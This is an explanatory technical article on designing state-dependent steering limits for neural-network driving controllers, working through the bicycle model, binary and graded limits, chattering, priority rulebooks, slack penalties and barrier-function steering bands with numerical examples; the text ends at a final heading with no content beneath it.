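# State-dependent limits on the steering output of learned driving controllers

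## Learned steering controllers and limits that depend on vehicle state

A state-dependent steering limit restricts the commands a car's controller may give, based on where the car is and how it is moving. For example, the controller may steer a little to either side in the middle of the lane. Near the lane edge it may not steer outwards, and even closer to the edge it must steer back. Engineers especially want such limits for learned controllers, which are neural networks that turn sensor readings or state estimates into driving commands. This is because a learned controller gets its steering law from training examples, and reading the network's weights does not show what it will do in a situation the examples left out.

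### What the controller takes in and puts out

Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trace learned driving controllers to ALVINN, a network of the late 1980s that mapped road images to steering commands, and to PilotNet, a later convolutional network that learned to steer from camera images of human driving. Inputs now include cameras, lidar, radar, the car's own motion, maps, route commands and, in some systems, plain language. The output may be steering and throttle or a whole planned trajectory.

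*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) notes that most vision-based planners now output waypoints, a series of positions for the car to pass through. A simple feedback controller then converts the waypoints into a steering angle, and this conversion adds errors of its own. A limit on steering therefore has to act on the final steering command, whatever the network itself produces.

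In *Imitation Learning with Stability and Safety Guarantees*, Yin, Seiler and colleagues (2020) trained a network with two layers of ten neurons. It takes in the car's lateral offset, its heading error and the rate of change of each, and outputs the front-wheel angle. In *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance*, Lee and Kong (2025) built a network to control a skidding car. Its inputs are eight values for the car's motion and 90 distances to the nearest obstacle or road boundary, one per degree of view ahead. It outputs a pedal position and how fast to turn the steering wheel.

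### Why a good average does not bound the worst output

Developers who train a network on recorded driving usually minimise its average error against what the human or expert driver did, and they often judge it by the same average. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) tested how well that average predicts driving performance. They trained 45 networks to steer in CARLA, a driving simulator, measured each one's mean squared steering error on recordings, and then let it drive. Among the better half of the networks, in a town and weather new to them, the correlation between error and completed trips had a magnitude of only 0.39. Two of the networks had similar prediction error, yet one finished most of its trips and the other crashed in every trial. Both often strayed from the expert's steering, but the crashing network's trace stood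 out for one large, brief mistake in a turn.

Averaging hides such mistakes. An hour of recording at 10 frames a second makes 36,000 frames. Suppose a network steers perfectly in all of them except for one second, or ten frames, in which it is off by 1°. Its mean squared error is 10 × 1² / 36,000, or about 0.0003 square degrees, which is close to perfect.

Recordings also contain little driving near the lane edge, where a steering limit matters most, because competent drivers seldom go there. A network that drifts off the expert's path reaches states that were rare in its training data, makes larger errors there, and drifts further. Codevilla and colleagues found indirect support for this when the correlation rose to 0.77 after the validation set included views from cameras pointing 30° left and right, which resemble what a car's camera records when the car points the wrong way.

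Researchers disagree about how well improved offline scores can predict closed-loop driving. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results and found no significant link between trajectory error and driving score across seven methods (rank correlation −0.36, p = 0.43). A composite score that penalises collisions and leaving the road had a much stronger correlation, 0.90 across eight methods. Aich and colleagues got less encouraging results when they tested 82 variants of one planner in CARLA. The best offline metric they found, which gives more weight to frames where the network is uncertain, reached 0.69, and the composite score did worse. *DriveE2E* (2025) partly supports using plain trajectory error on varied scenarios, because of its five baseline models, the one with the largest error also drove worst, though the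 one with the smallest error did not drive best.

The samples are small and the dispute is unresolved, but it matters little for steering limits. Even a perfect correlation could only be used to rank controllers by how well they drive overall, not to bound any controller's output in its worst frame.

Lee and Kong trained a version of their network in simulation to output a steering-wheel angle directly. It learned to swing the wheel from one stop to the other, turning it 900° in a single 0.05-second step, or 18,000° per second. They then changed the output to a turn rate between −1 and 1 and multiplied it by 700° per second, the maximum of a real steer-by-wire system, so that no set of weights could produce a faster command.

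### Vehicle state and the bicycle model

A cap of that kind is the same in every situation. A limit that varies with the situation needs measured quantities to vary with, and on a straight road four of them carry most of the information:

- lateral position, which gives the distance to edge d, the gap between the side of the car and the nearer lane edge
- heading ψ, the angle between the car's long axis and the road
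- speed v
- steering angle δ, the angle of the front road wheels

The worked example is a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) on a straight road. Its wheelbase L, the distance between its axles, is 2.8 m. Positive angles point towards the nearer edge. The numbers are illustrative and don't describe a particular vehicle.

The kinematic bicycle model connects these quantities. It merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one, lets only the front one steer, and assumes that neither slides sideways. *Modeling and Design of Longitudinal and Lateral Control System* (2023) gets the rate of turn from geometry. With the front wheel at angle δ the car runs on a circle of radius R, where tan δ = L/R, and at speed v on that circle its heading changes at v/R. Taking the car's position at the rear axle:

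lateral velocity = v sin ψ

heading rate = (v/L) tan δ

When the car points towards the nearer edge, the first line equals its outward lateral velocity w, the rate at which d decreases.

For small angles in radians, sin ψ is close to ψ and tan δ is close to δ. Lateral velocity becomes vψ and heading rate becomes vδ/L. *Autonomous Emergency Collision Avoidance and Stabilisation in Structured Environments* (2020) uses this form too, with an extra steering term in the lateral velocity because it follows the car's centre of gravity, a point ahead of the rear axle that moves sideways as soon as the front wheels turn. At constant speed, lateral acceleration is v times the heading rate, so

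lateral acceleration = v² × δ / L

In the example, v²/L is about 143 m/s² per radian, or 2.5 m/s² per degree. The one-second, one-degree mistake from the recording adds 0.0003 to the error score, but it moves a car that starts parallel to the road ½ × 2.5 × 1² = 1.25 m sideways. By the end of that second, the car is heading 7° off and drifting sideways at 2.5 m/s. A 1.8 m wide car that starts in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m to spare on each side, so it crosses the lane line.

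For a given steering angle, lateral acceleration grows with the square of speed. One degree of steering produces 0.16 m/s² at 5 m/s, a sixteenth of what it produces at 20 m/s, so a range of steering angles that suits a car park is far too wide for a main road.

The bicycle model ignores the car's mass and the forces on its tyres, so *Learning Model Predictive Control for Competitive Autonomous Racing* (2020) treats it as valid only at low speed. *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture* (2018) gives a more useful criterion, based on comparing the model with a much fuller simulation of a car on curves at different speeds. The model holds while lateral acceleration stays below 0.5μg, where μ is the friction coefficient between tyre and road and g is gravitational acceleration. It can therefore still be used at higher speeds if the steering stays gentle. On a road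 with μ = 1, the example car can steer about 2° before the model becomes doubtful, and on a slippery road with μ = 0.5, about 1°.

### The form of the limit

A state-dependent limit requires the steering output to lie in a band B(R) whenever the vehicle state lies in a region R. The band is an interval of steering angles, and a range of states that share one band is called a tier. The ends of a band can be constant or vary with the state within the region.

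*Trusted Neural Networks for Safety-Constrained Autonomous Control* (Ghosh, Mercier and colleagues, 2018) used a rule of this form in a racing simulator. The rule applies only when the car's track position passes 0.75 on either side of the centre. The steering angle minus the car's angle to the track must then have the sign that points back to the middle. Because this limits the direction of the wheels relative to the track rather than the car, a car that already points outwards has to steer back harder to satisfy the rule.

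A fixed actuator limit is the degenerate case in which R contains every state. Lee and Kong's limit of 700° per second is one example. Another is the front-wheel angle limit of ±π/6 (30°) that Yin and colleagues set on the conventional controller used as their network's teacher. Such limits protect the hardware and keep steering commands reasonable during training, but they do little for lane keeping at speed. In the example car, 30° of steering would require a lateral acceleration of about 75 m/s², over seven times gravity, and the tyres would lose grip long before that.

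A requirement such as "stay in the lane" constrains the car's state rather than the steering command. Yin and colleagues use a requirement of this kind, which they call the safety condition. At every time step, the lateral offset must be within 2 m, the heading error within 1 radian, and the rates of both within set bounds. An output limit can be checked from one state and one command, but checking a requirement on the state involves predicting how the car will move afterwards, which takes a vehicle model and an argument that covers later time steps.

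Obeying the steering limits is neither necessary nor sufficient for staying in the lane. Suppose the limits forbid steering outward near the lane edge, and the car is 0.2 m from the edge and drifting out at 1 m/s. A controller that holds the wheels straight obeys the limits but crosses the edge a fifth of a second later. Another controller might violate the limits for one frame in the middle of a wide lane and never come near the edge. A separate proof is therefore needed to show that a given set of limits keeps the car in its lane.

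### Binary and graded, hard and soft

A binary limit is inactive on one side of a single threshold and fully active on the other. A graded limit tightens in steps or continuously as the vehicle's state gets worse. Either kind can be hard, meaning no steering command may exceed it, or soft, meaning a command may exceed it at a penalty.

| | Hard | Soft |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | Within a set distance of the edge, the car never steers outwards | Within a set distance of the edge, outward steering costs a penalty |
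| Graded | The largest outward angle shrinks as the edge gets nearer, and no command may exceed it | The largest outward angle shrinks in the same way, but exceeding it only costs a penalty |

One system can combine a hard limit and a soft preference on the same quantity. Lee and Kong cap the steering rate at 700° per second, and during training they also reward the network for turning the wheel more slowly than that.

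"Graded" can describe a band that varies with the state, as in the lower row of the table, or a penalty that varies with how important the rule is. Ghosh and colleagues use only the second. Their lane-edge rule is binary, with no effect at track position 0.74 and full effect at 0.76. They vary a weight λ on the rules in the training objective, which trades obedience to the rules against fidelity to the recorded driving. An engineer who reads "the lane-edge limit is graded" might build a narrowing band or might increase a weight, and the resulting cars would behave quite differently near the line. It is safer to keep "graded" for the band and call the other a weighted penalty.

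Increasing the penalty weight λ does not turn a soft limit into a hard one. Ghosh and colleagues suggest a very high λ for rules that need strict enforcement, but their results give reason for caution. In a toy problem with two lanes, training with the penalty at λ = 1 cut the probability of one forbidden turn from about 0.1 to 0.009, still above the required zero. A higher λ would cut it further. But in the racing simulator, setting λ too high made training worse, especially for the part of the network that learned the rules.

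These distinctions determine the order in which to build such a limit. The designer chooses the limit's shape first, because a single threshold and a graded band need different numbers. Those numbers are calculated from the bicycle model and the car's speed, heading and distance to the edge. Only then can the designer write a specification precise enough for a tool to check. The code that enforces the limit comes next, because it needs the specification to determine how to handle a command outside the band. Training follows enforcement, since the enforcement method changes the data the network learns from. Verification requires the finished network, so it comes after training. Testing on a real car is the last step, and it can expose wrong assumptions about tyres, sensors or delays in all the earlier ones.

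## Choosing between one threshold and graded limits

A graded limit acts earlier and more gently than a binary one. The choice between them depends mainly on how much room the car needs to stop drifting outwards.

### How late a correction can start

A car that drifts towards the edge at speed w, and slows that drift at a constant rate a, travels w²/(2a) before the drift stops. To stop exactly at the edge from distance d, it needs

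a = w²/(2d)

At 20 m/s the example car drifts at 0.5 m/s when it points only 1.4° away from the direction of the road. Each degree of steering gives 2.5 m/s² of lateral acceleration, so the correction takes these values:

| Distance to edge when the correction begins | Lateral deceleration needed | Inward steering | Time to stop the drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.042 m | 3 m/s² | 1.2° | 0.17 s |
| 0.125 m | 1 m/s² | 0.4° | 0.5 s |
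| 0.25 m | 0.5 m/s² | 0.2° | 1 s |

On a dry road the tyres can supply any of these decelerations, but delay can make the correction too late. If 0.1 s passes between measuring the position and turning the wheels, the car moves another 0.05 m towards the line, more than the 0.042 m that remains at the latest trigger. The car has then already crossed the line when the correction starts, and it ends up 5 cm over. The same delay raises the deceleration needed from 1 to 1.7 m/s² with a trigger at 0.125 m, but only from 0.5 to 0.6 m/s² with a trigger at 0.25 m.

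Starting a correction early also helps on ice. With a friction coefficient of 0.2, the tyres can provide at most about 2 m/s² of lateral acceleration, so a correction that needs 3 m/s² is impossible however quickly the controller steers.

A threshold based on distance alone also has to work for every drift speed. With 0.1 s of delay and 3 m/s² of deceleration, a car drifting at 1 m/s has to start correcting 0.27 m from the edge, but one drifting at 0.2 m/s can wait until it is 0.03 m away. A fixed threshold of 0.27 m is safe for both, but it interrupts the slower car ten times further from the edge than necessary.

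The designer can fix this without adding tiers by triggering the limit on the deceleration the car would need instead of on its distance. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, derive such a boundary for a car driving towards a wall. If a is the hardest deceleration available and d is the distance to the wall, the car can still stop if its approach speed is at most √(2ad). A limit that activates just inside this curve is still binary, but its threshold depends on both distance and drift speed.

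### The case for a single threshold

A limit that acts late rarely disturbs ordinary driving. Hobbs and colleagues describe a late-acting system on F-16 fighter jets, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. It leaves the pilot in control until the aircraft is about to hit the ground, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g. Its main requirements, in order of precedence, were to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. Avoiding interference mattered because pilots could turn the system off, and one pilot said that a single false activation would probably make pilots do so.

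To find out how late the system should act, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive toward the ground at various angles and speeds and start a recovery when they became uncomfortable. The designers settled on 1.5 seconds, and did not count an activation as a nuisance if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible recovery.

Car designers could use the pilots' measure, but probably not their 1.5-second threshold. A car drifting at 0.5 m/s moves 0.75 m in that time, and the example car has only 0.85 m to spare on each side when it is centred. A steering limit with that threshold could therefore intervene when the car is almost in the middle of the lane.

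A single threshold also leaves less to verify. If a designer divides the distance to the edge into four ranges and the speed into three, graded limits have 12 tiers, each with a band that the designer has to justify, prove and test at its borders. A single threshold over the same three speed ranges needs three bands.

A single threshold also makes responsibility clearer. After an incident, an engineer can check the log to see whether the car had crossed the threshold, and so whether the network or the limit controlled the steering. When a graded band trims the network's output slightly for several seconds, the network and the limit both contribute to the car's path.

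### Evidence from a simulated blimp and a small robot

Very few experiments seem to compare graded and binary intervention in lane keeping. The closest comparison comes from robot navigation. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) tested three safety filters, which are programs that replace a controller's unsafe commands. All three use a precomputed function V, which is positive where the vehicle can still avoid every obstacle and zero at the boundary of that region.

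- The switching filter leaves the controller alone while V is positive. At the boundary it applies the command that increases V fastest.
- The smoothed switching filter waits for the same boundary, but then picks the command closest to the controller's that keeps V from falling further.
- The blending filter is always active. It stops V from falling faster than γV, where γ is a constant the designer picks, so the vehicle may approach an obstacle quickly from far away but only slowly from nearby.

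The researchers simulated a blimp flying at 2 m/s among spherical obstacles, using a controller deliberately built to ignore them. Both switching filters let the blimp clip the obstacles slightly, because it could cross the boundary between time steps. The blending filter kept it clear of them. The plain switching filter needed the least computing time, but it produced high jerk and used a lot of control energy. The smoothed version reduced both.

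They then ran the filters at 0.3 m/s on a Turtlebot, a wheeled robot. This time the switching filters activated at V = 0.05 instead of zero, and the robot had no collisions.

The late trigger therefore caused the collisions, and the full-strength response caused most of the jerk. A designer can change each separately. A binary limit with a small safety margin and a correction no larger than necessary would avoid much of both problems, which weakens the argument for tiers.

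The blending filter also needed careful tuning. With γ = 0.75 the blimp took a long, winding route to its goal, while with γ = 4 it passed close to the obstacles. On the robot, the more cautious of two settings kept the most distance but increased energy and jerk. Borquez and colleagues recommend blending with a high γ, which behaves much like the smoothed switching filter but starts early enough to avoid accidental contact. Their robot moved at walking pace or slower and could not lose tyre grip, so the ranking might not hold for a car at 20 m/s.

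Published steering controllers with explicit tiers based on lane position also seem scarce. Ghosh and colleagues' lane-edge rule is binary. *Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing* (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a yes-or-no reward for staying on the track with costs based on how close the car is to spinning or sliding, but the reward and costs shape the network's training and do not limit its output. Production cars do have graded steering limits, though these usually depend on speed rather than lane position.

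### Steps, straight lines and curves

Suppose a designer allows 1° of outward steering when the car is more than 0.6 m from the edge and none when it is closer than 0.2 m. Between those distances, the limit can follow a step, a straight line or a curve.

A stepped band might allow 0.5° everywhere between 0.2 m and 0.6 m. Each tier has a constant band, which is easy to read and check. But if the network is steering as far outwards as the band allows when the car crosses a border between tiers, the permitted angle drops by 0.5° at once. Lateral acceleration then changes by 1.25 m/s² as fast as the steering can move, and passengers will feel it.

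Linear interpolation spreads the same change over the whole distance. The permitted angle falls by 2.5° per metre, or 1.25° per second for a car drifting at 0.5 m/s. If the software updates ten times a second, each update changes the lateral acceleration by about 0.3 m/s². The designer still has to justify the two end points, but not a threshold between them.

A curve can also remove the corners at the two ends of the line, or follow the square-root shape of the stopping boundary. But it is harder to read, and a verification tool that handles only linear inequalities must approximate it with straight segments.

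Continuous limits can also tighten faster than the vehicle can respond. In *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021) use a speed limit that falls linearly as the spacecraft approaches the docking target, from about 4.3 m/s at 1 km to 0.6 m/s at 100 m. They had to prove that the thrusters could always slow the spacecraft as quickly as the limit falls. The hardest case was at the greatest distance, where the permitted speed is highest.

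A graded limit on a car's lateral velocity can require only gentle correction near the edge of the lane but its hardest correction in the middle. One such limit is w ≤ kd, where w is the car's velocity toward the edge, d is its distance from the edge, and k is a constant. A car moving exactly at the limit has to reduce w at the rate kw, which equals k²d. With k = 2 per second, that is a comfortable 1 m/s² at 0.25 m from the edge, but 3.4 m/s² at 0.85 m, in the middle of the lane.

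### Chattering at a border

*Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems* (2013) defines chattering as frequent jumps in a signal, or in a controller's mode, over a given time. A steering limit can chatter when the network steers toward a path that is closer to the road edge than the limit's threshold. Suppose the limit activates 0.2 m from the edge and the network steers toward a path 0.15 m from it. The limit forces the car inwards until it passes 0.2 m, then releases it, and the network steers out again. Sensor noise can have a similar effect. If the car runs parallel to the edge at 0.2 m and its measured position varies by 2 cm, the limit switches on and off at random.

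Hobbs and colleagues warn that chattering can wear out actuators, interrupt other components and make interventions feel abrupt to passengers. They list two remedies, hysteresis and interpolation.

Hysteresis uses different thresholds for switching on and off. For example, the limit could activate at 0.2 m and release at 0.3 m. The gap has to be wider than the sensor noise, or the noise can still switch the limit on and off. A stronger version latches the limit until the vehicle meets a separate release condition, just as the F-16 system holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course.

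The drawback is that position alone no longer determines the band. At 0.25 m, the limit may or may not apply, depending on where the car has just been. The software has to store which band the car is in, and anyone verifying the system has to cover both cases.

Interpolation mixes the network's command with the corrective one as the car nears the threshold. *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis* uses this method, with a parameter that sets how early the mixing begins. Mixing removes the jump at the threshold but interferes with the network earlier than a binary limit would. Splitting one large step into several small tiers has limited benefit, because each jump is smaller but there are more borders where the steering can chatter.

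*Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (2023) proposes measuring the problem by the largest correction the filter makes and by how fast the commands change over a whole run. An engineer can also calculate the rate of change for the controller without a filter to see how much of the jerkiness the filter added.

### Restricting only outward steering

A band that narrows from both sides can block the correction the car needs. If the band shrinks to ±0.2° near the edge, a car that is 0.125 m from the edge and drifting outward at 0.5 m/s can't get the 0.4° of inward steering it needs, so it crosses the line.

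A lane-edge limit should therefore lower the cap on outward steering and leave inward steering mostly unrestricted. The rule in Ghosh and colleagues' simulator is one-sided in this way. One-sided limits also chatter less, because the new cap changes nothing if the network is already steering inwards when the car crosses a threshold.

Inward steering still needs a limit because too much of it could take the car out the other side of the lane. If the example car has stopped drifting but holds 1.2° of inward steering for another second, it moves 1.5 m across the lane, and it has only 1.7 m of room across the whole lane.

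Very close to the edge, capping outward steering does not stop a car that is already drifting out. The band there must require a minimum inward steering angle, which the stopping formula gives.

### When limits conflict

Even a well-designed lane-edge limit can prevent the right action. Suppose an obstacle appears 25 m ahead of the example car, which is travelling at 20 m/s and must move 1.2 m sideways within 1.25 seconds to miss it. Steering 0.6° towards the nearer edge would be enough, but the line is only 0.85 m away, so a hard lane-edge limit prevents the swerve. Braking at 7 m/s² would not stop the car in time, and it would hit the obstacle at about 7 m/s (25 km/h).

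Some conflicts between control goals ease when the designer bounds a quantity instead of forcing it to a target. Gacsi, Kiss and Molnar (2025), in *Braking within Barriers*, consider a car that brakes with its left and right wheels on surfaces of different grip. Braking as hard as possible on both sides rotates the car and can make it spin, while braking equally prevents the rotation but lengthens the stop. Their controller lets the car rotate and slide a little, up to a set bound, so it can brake harder.

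But no adjustment can make a 1.2 m swerve fit into 0.85 m, so the designer has to decide which rule the car should break. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) presents a method for this, developed at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company. A rulebook is a set of rules ranked by priority, and each rule assigns a number to how badly a planned outcome breaks it. If avoiding a collision ranks above staying behind a double line, the car crosses the line to avoid the obstacle.

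How violations are scored matters because the car may have to break a rule. Censi and colleagues give the example of a 45 km/h speed limit. If obeying the limit scores 0 and breaking it scores 1, a car that must briefly exceed 45 km/h has no reason to slow down again. They suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the excess speed. The same reasoning applies to a lane edge, where crossing the line by 10 cm for half a second should count for less than driving in the next lane. This is a good argument for grading the penalty, but it doesn't show that the steering band needs tiers.

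A rulebook can leave two rules unranked until someone decides between them. Censi and colleagues do this with lane keeping and minimum clearance from obstacles. The car passes an obstacle within its lane if lane keeping ranks higher, and crosses the line to leave more room if clearance does. Vehicle dynamics don't determine which rule should rank higher, so an engineer shouldn't make that decision implicitly by picking a threshold.

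Priorities can also change with the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, sorts rules into groups such as safety, road compliance and passenger comfort, because ranking every pair of rules separately would take too long. For instance, it lets an ambulance on duty put progress above road compliance and drive briefly against traffic. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) continues the work on strict rankings, in which no gain on a lower rule can make up for a worse result on a higher one.

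Strict ranking is slow to compute because, in every control cycle, a planner typically optimises for the top rule, fixes that result, then optimises for the next rule, and so on.

### Slack variables

A faster alternative puts all the rules into one optimisation and lets each of them stretch at a price. The designer adds a slack variable s, which is zero or positive, to the limit:

outward steering ≤ limit + s

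The optimiser's objective then includes a penalty that grows with s. The optimiser always finds a command that satisfies the stretched limit, even when the original limits contradict each other, and the value of s shows how far the limit was stretched.

*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner built on this principle at TORC Robotics, a self-driving truck company. The planner sorts nine families of rules into four priority levels: safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency. Each level has a far larger penalty weight than the one below it. Only the physical bounds on acceleration, steering and speed are hard limits. The rules for avoiding collisions and staying within the road edge are soft, although they carry the largest weight. The planner took a median of 28 milliseconds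 to compute a plan. It also recorded how far it relaxed each rule so that engineers could check its decisions afterwards.

Weights only approximate a ranking. A large enough gain in comfort or progress can still outweigh a small safety violation. How easily that happens depends on the form of the penalty. Suppose each degree of steering beyond the limit brings a benefit c, and the designer charges a penalty of ρs². The net cost, ρs² − cs, is lowest at

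s = c/(2ρ)

This is above zero for any ρ, so the optimiser always exceeds the limit slightly. With a linear penalty ρs, the net penalty is (ρ − c)s, which is smallest at s = 0 once ρ exceeds c. A linear penalty with a large enough weight therefore enforces the limit exactly whenever the limit can be met.

Hajieghrary and colleagues knew this but chose the squared penalty because it made their solver much more reliable over about 28,000 runs. They compared the planner with recordings of human driving in 150 scenarios. Averaged over 16 safety and regulatory rules, the planner and the human drivers had almost equal compliance. But the planner's compliance with the rule on staying on the drivable surface was 2.1 percentage points lower, mainly in scenarios where it had chosen a very different path from the human driver. The researchers do not present the planner as a formally safe controller.

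A designer who needs a hard lane-edge limit can keep it and write the exception into it. For example, the limit could widen when the next lane is free and the car can no longer stop before an obstacle. The limit is then only as reliable as the obstacle detector, since a false detection would let the car steer over the line when nothing is in its way.

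## Calculating steering bands from lane position, heading and speed

To calculate a band, the designer needs to know how much room the car has and how hard it may correct. The example car has 0.85 m on each side when centred, or 0.70 m if its mirrors stick out by 0.15 m and must also stay inside the lane. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) counts the mirrors in the width of a simulated Tesla Model 3, which leaves 0.668 m on each side in a 3.5 m lane.

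Ghalan and colleagues use this room to calculate a fixed steering tolerance. A constant steering error Δδ that lasts T seconds moves the car v²T²Δδ/(2L) sideways, and they find that their car can tolerate a sustained error of 0.84° at 8.9 m/s. This figure applies to a car that starts in the middle of the lane and parallel to it. A car already near the edge or heading toward it can tolerate less.

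The correction authority A is the largest lateral acceleration that may be assumed when calculating the limits. In *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) set it at 0.3g, or 2.9 m/s², to keep the driver comfortable and stay within the forces the car can produce. The worked example uses 3 m/s², which requires 1.20° of steering at 20 m/s.

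### The margin

With the full authority A, the stopping distance is w²/(2A). Subtracting it from the distance to the edge gives the margin

h = d − w²/(2A)

which is the room that would be left after a full correction. At w = 0.5 m/s the stopping distance is 0.042 m, so a centred car has a margin of 0.81 m and a car 0.10 m from the edge has 0.058 m. If h is negative, the car will cross the line by that amount even if it corrects as hard as A allows.

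Ames and colleagues use the same margin for lane keeping, with 0.9 m of room. They also show that zero is the right boundary, because during a full correction the stopping distance shrinks exactly as fast as the car uses up its room, so h stays constant until the drift stops. Any state with h at or above zero therefore belongs to the recoverable set, the states from which some permitted steering keeps the car in its lane indefinitely. In this simple model the set has a formula, while *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) computes such sets numerically.

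### The barrier condition

A limit that acted only at h = 0 would be binary, and would demand the full 1.20° at the last moment. A barrier condition acts earlier. Like the blending filter that Borquez and colleagues tested, it limits how fast the margin may shrink:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The constant α has units of 1/s. With α = 2, a 0.4 m margin may shrink at up to 0.8 m/s, and a 0.1 m margin at up to 0.2 m/s. The margin therefore takes at least 0.35 seconds to halve, and it never reaches zero.

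To turn this into a steering limit, let a be the car's outward acceleration. The distance d falls at the rate w, and the stopping distance w²/(2A) grows at the rate wa/A. Together they give

dh/dt = −w − wa/A = −w(1 + a/A)

The barrier condition then becomes

w(1 + a/A) ≤ αh

and for a car that is drifting outwards, so that w is above zero, dividing by w gives

a ≤ A(αh/w − 1)

If w is zero or negative, the car isn't approaching this edge and the condition sets no limit.

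For example, a car 0.20 m from the edge and drifting at 0.5 m/s has a margin of 0.158 m, so αh/w is 2 × 0.158 / 0.5 = 0.633. Its outward acceleration may be at most 3 × (0.633 − 1) = −1.1 m/s², which means it must accelerate inwards. At 2.5 m/s² per degree, this takes at least 0.44° of inward steering, so the outward limit is −0.44°.

The same calculation gives +0.52° at 0.40 m and −0.92° at 0.10 m.

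As long as h is at or above zero, the right-hand side of the condition can't fall below −A, so the limit never requires a harder correction than the car is allowed to make. Gacsi and colleagues warn that once a vehicle's inputs are limited, an arbitrary margin function may require a command that doesn't exist. The obvious choice, h = d, has this problem. Its rate of change is −w, which doesn't include the steering angle, so the condition becomes w ≤ αd. A car drifting at 0.5 m/s at 0.10 m from the edge would have to slow its drift to 0.2 m/s at once, which no steering can do.

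### Choosing α

The designer chooses α, and it changes the limits a great deal. For a drift of 0.5 m/s:

| α (per second) | Limit at 0.40 m | Limit at 0.20 m | Limit at 0.10 m | Distance at which the limit reaches 0° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.34° | −0.82° | −1.06° | 0.54 m |
| 2 | +0.52° | −0.44° | −0.92° | 0.29 m |
| 4 | +2.25° | +0.32° | −0.64° | 0.17 m |

With α = 1, a car drifting at 0.5 m/s has to start correcting when it is 0.31 m from the middle of the lane. With α = 4, it can keep steering outwards until it is 0.17 m from the edge. As α grows further, the limit approaches the binary limit, which has no effect until the car is 0.042 m from the edge and then requires the full correction.

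With a perfect model, safety does not depend on α. Cavorsi, Khajenejad and colleagues (2020) show in *Tractable Compositions of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* that a discrete-time controller only has to keep h at or above zero at the next step, and that adding any term like αh rules out some safe commands. They add that the extra term may still help when the vehicle model is slightly wrong. A moderate α therefore makes corrections gentler but more frequent, and gives some tolerance of model error.

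### From the formula to a table

To get tiers, the designer divides the distance to the lane edge into ranges and gives each range the limit that applies at the end closest to the edge.

| Distance to edge | Outward limit | Inward limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40–0.85 m | +0.52° | −1.20° |
| 0.20–0.40 m | −0.44° | −1.20° |
| 0.10–0.20 m | −0.92° | −1.20° |
| Under 0.10 m | −1.20° | −1.20° |

A distance exactly on the border between two ranges belongs to the one further from the edge. In the last tier, the band narrows to a single steering angle, the full correction.

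The inward limit of −1.20° is safe for the other edge because that edge is at least 0.85 m away. At that distance, the same formula allows up to 2.69° of steering towards the edge, even if the car is already drifting towards it at 0.5 m/s.

Although the calculation used a drift of 0.5 m/s, the table holds for every drift from 0 to 0.5 m/s. Writing out the term that contains h shows why:

αh/w = αd/w − αw/(2A)

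The limit gets tighter as the drift w grows, because the first part shrinks and the part subtracted from it grows. It gets looser as the distance d grows. Each row uses the smallest distance and the largest drift in its tier, which is the strictest combination. A car drifting at 0.25 m/s at 0.20 m from the edge could safely steer outwards by 0.62°, but under the table's limit it must steer inwards by 0.44°.

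A car that drifts into the second tier at 0.5 m/s and steers −0.44° stops drifting after 0.11 m, at 0.29 m from the edge, so it never reaches the lower tiers. Those tiers matter for cars that a gust or a late lane detection has put there, or that were already there when the controller took over.

### Why distance alone is not enough

Suppose the example car is 0.10 m from the edge and points 3° outwards. It drifts outwards at 20 × sin 3° = 1.05 m/s and needs 1.05² / 6 = 0.18 m to stop drifting, so no permitted steering can keep it inside the line. Even if the controller steers −1.20° at once, the car crosses the line about 0.11 seconds later and ends up 8 cm over it. Stopping the drift in time would take 5.5 m/s² of lateral acceleration, or 2.2° of steering, which is nearly twice the authority and beyond the range in which the bicycle model is reliable.

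Another car at the same distance of 0.10 m is drifting at 0.2 m/s and can stop that drift within 7 mm, but a table based only on distance gives both cars the same steering band.

A car can reach the dangerous state while obeying the tier table. If a centred car holds the permitted +0.52°, it reaches the 0.40 m border pointing 3.1° outwards and drifting at 1.08 m/s, more than twice the drift the table was built for. The lower tiers would still stop the drift 5 cm from the edge if the steering responded instantly, but the car ends up 10 cm over the line if each new limit takes effect 0.1 seconds late.

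The table therefore needs a cap on drift as well. The simplest cap forbids outward steering once w reaches 0.5 m/s, which at 20 m/s means a heading of 1.4°. A centred car holding its steering at +0.52° reaches that cap after 0.38 seconds, having moved 0.10 m sideways, and then has to straighten its wheels. *Correctness Guarantees for the Composition of Lane Keeping and Adaptive Cruise Control* (Xu, Grizzle and colleagues, 2016) includes similar caps in its lane-keeping requirements, which bound the car's lateral velocity, heading and rate of turn as well as its position.

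### Corrections that the car does not need

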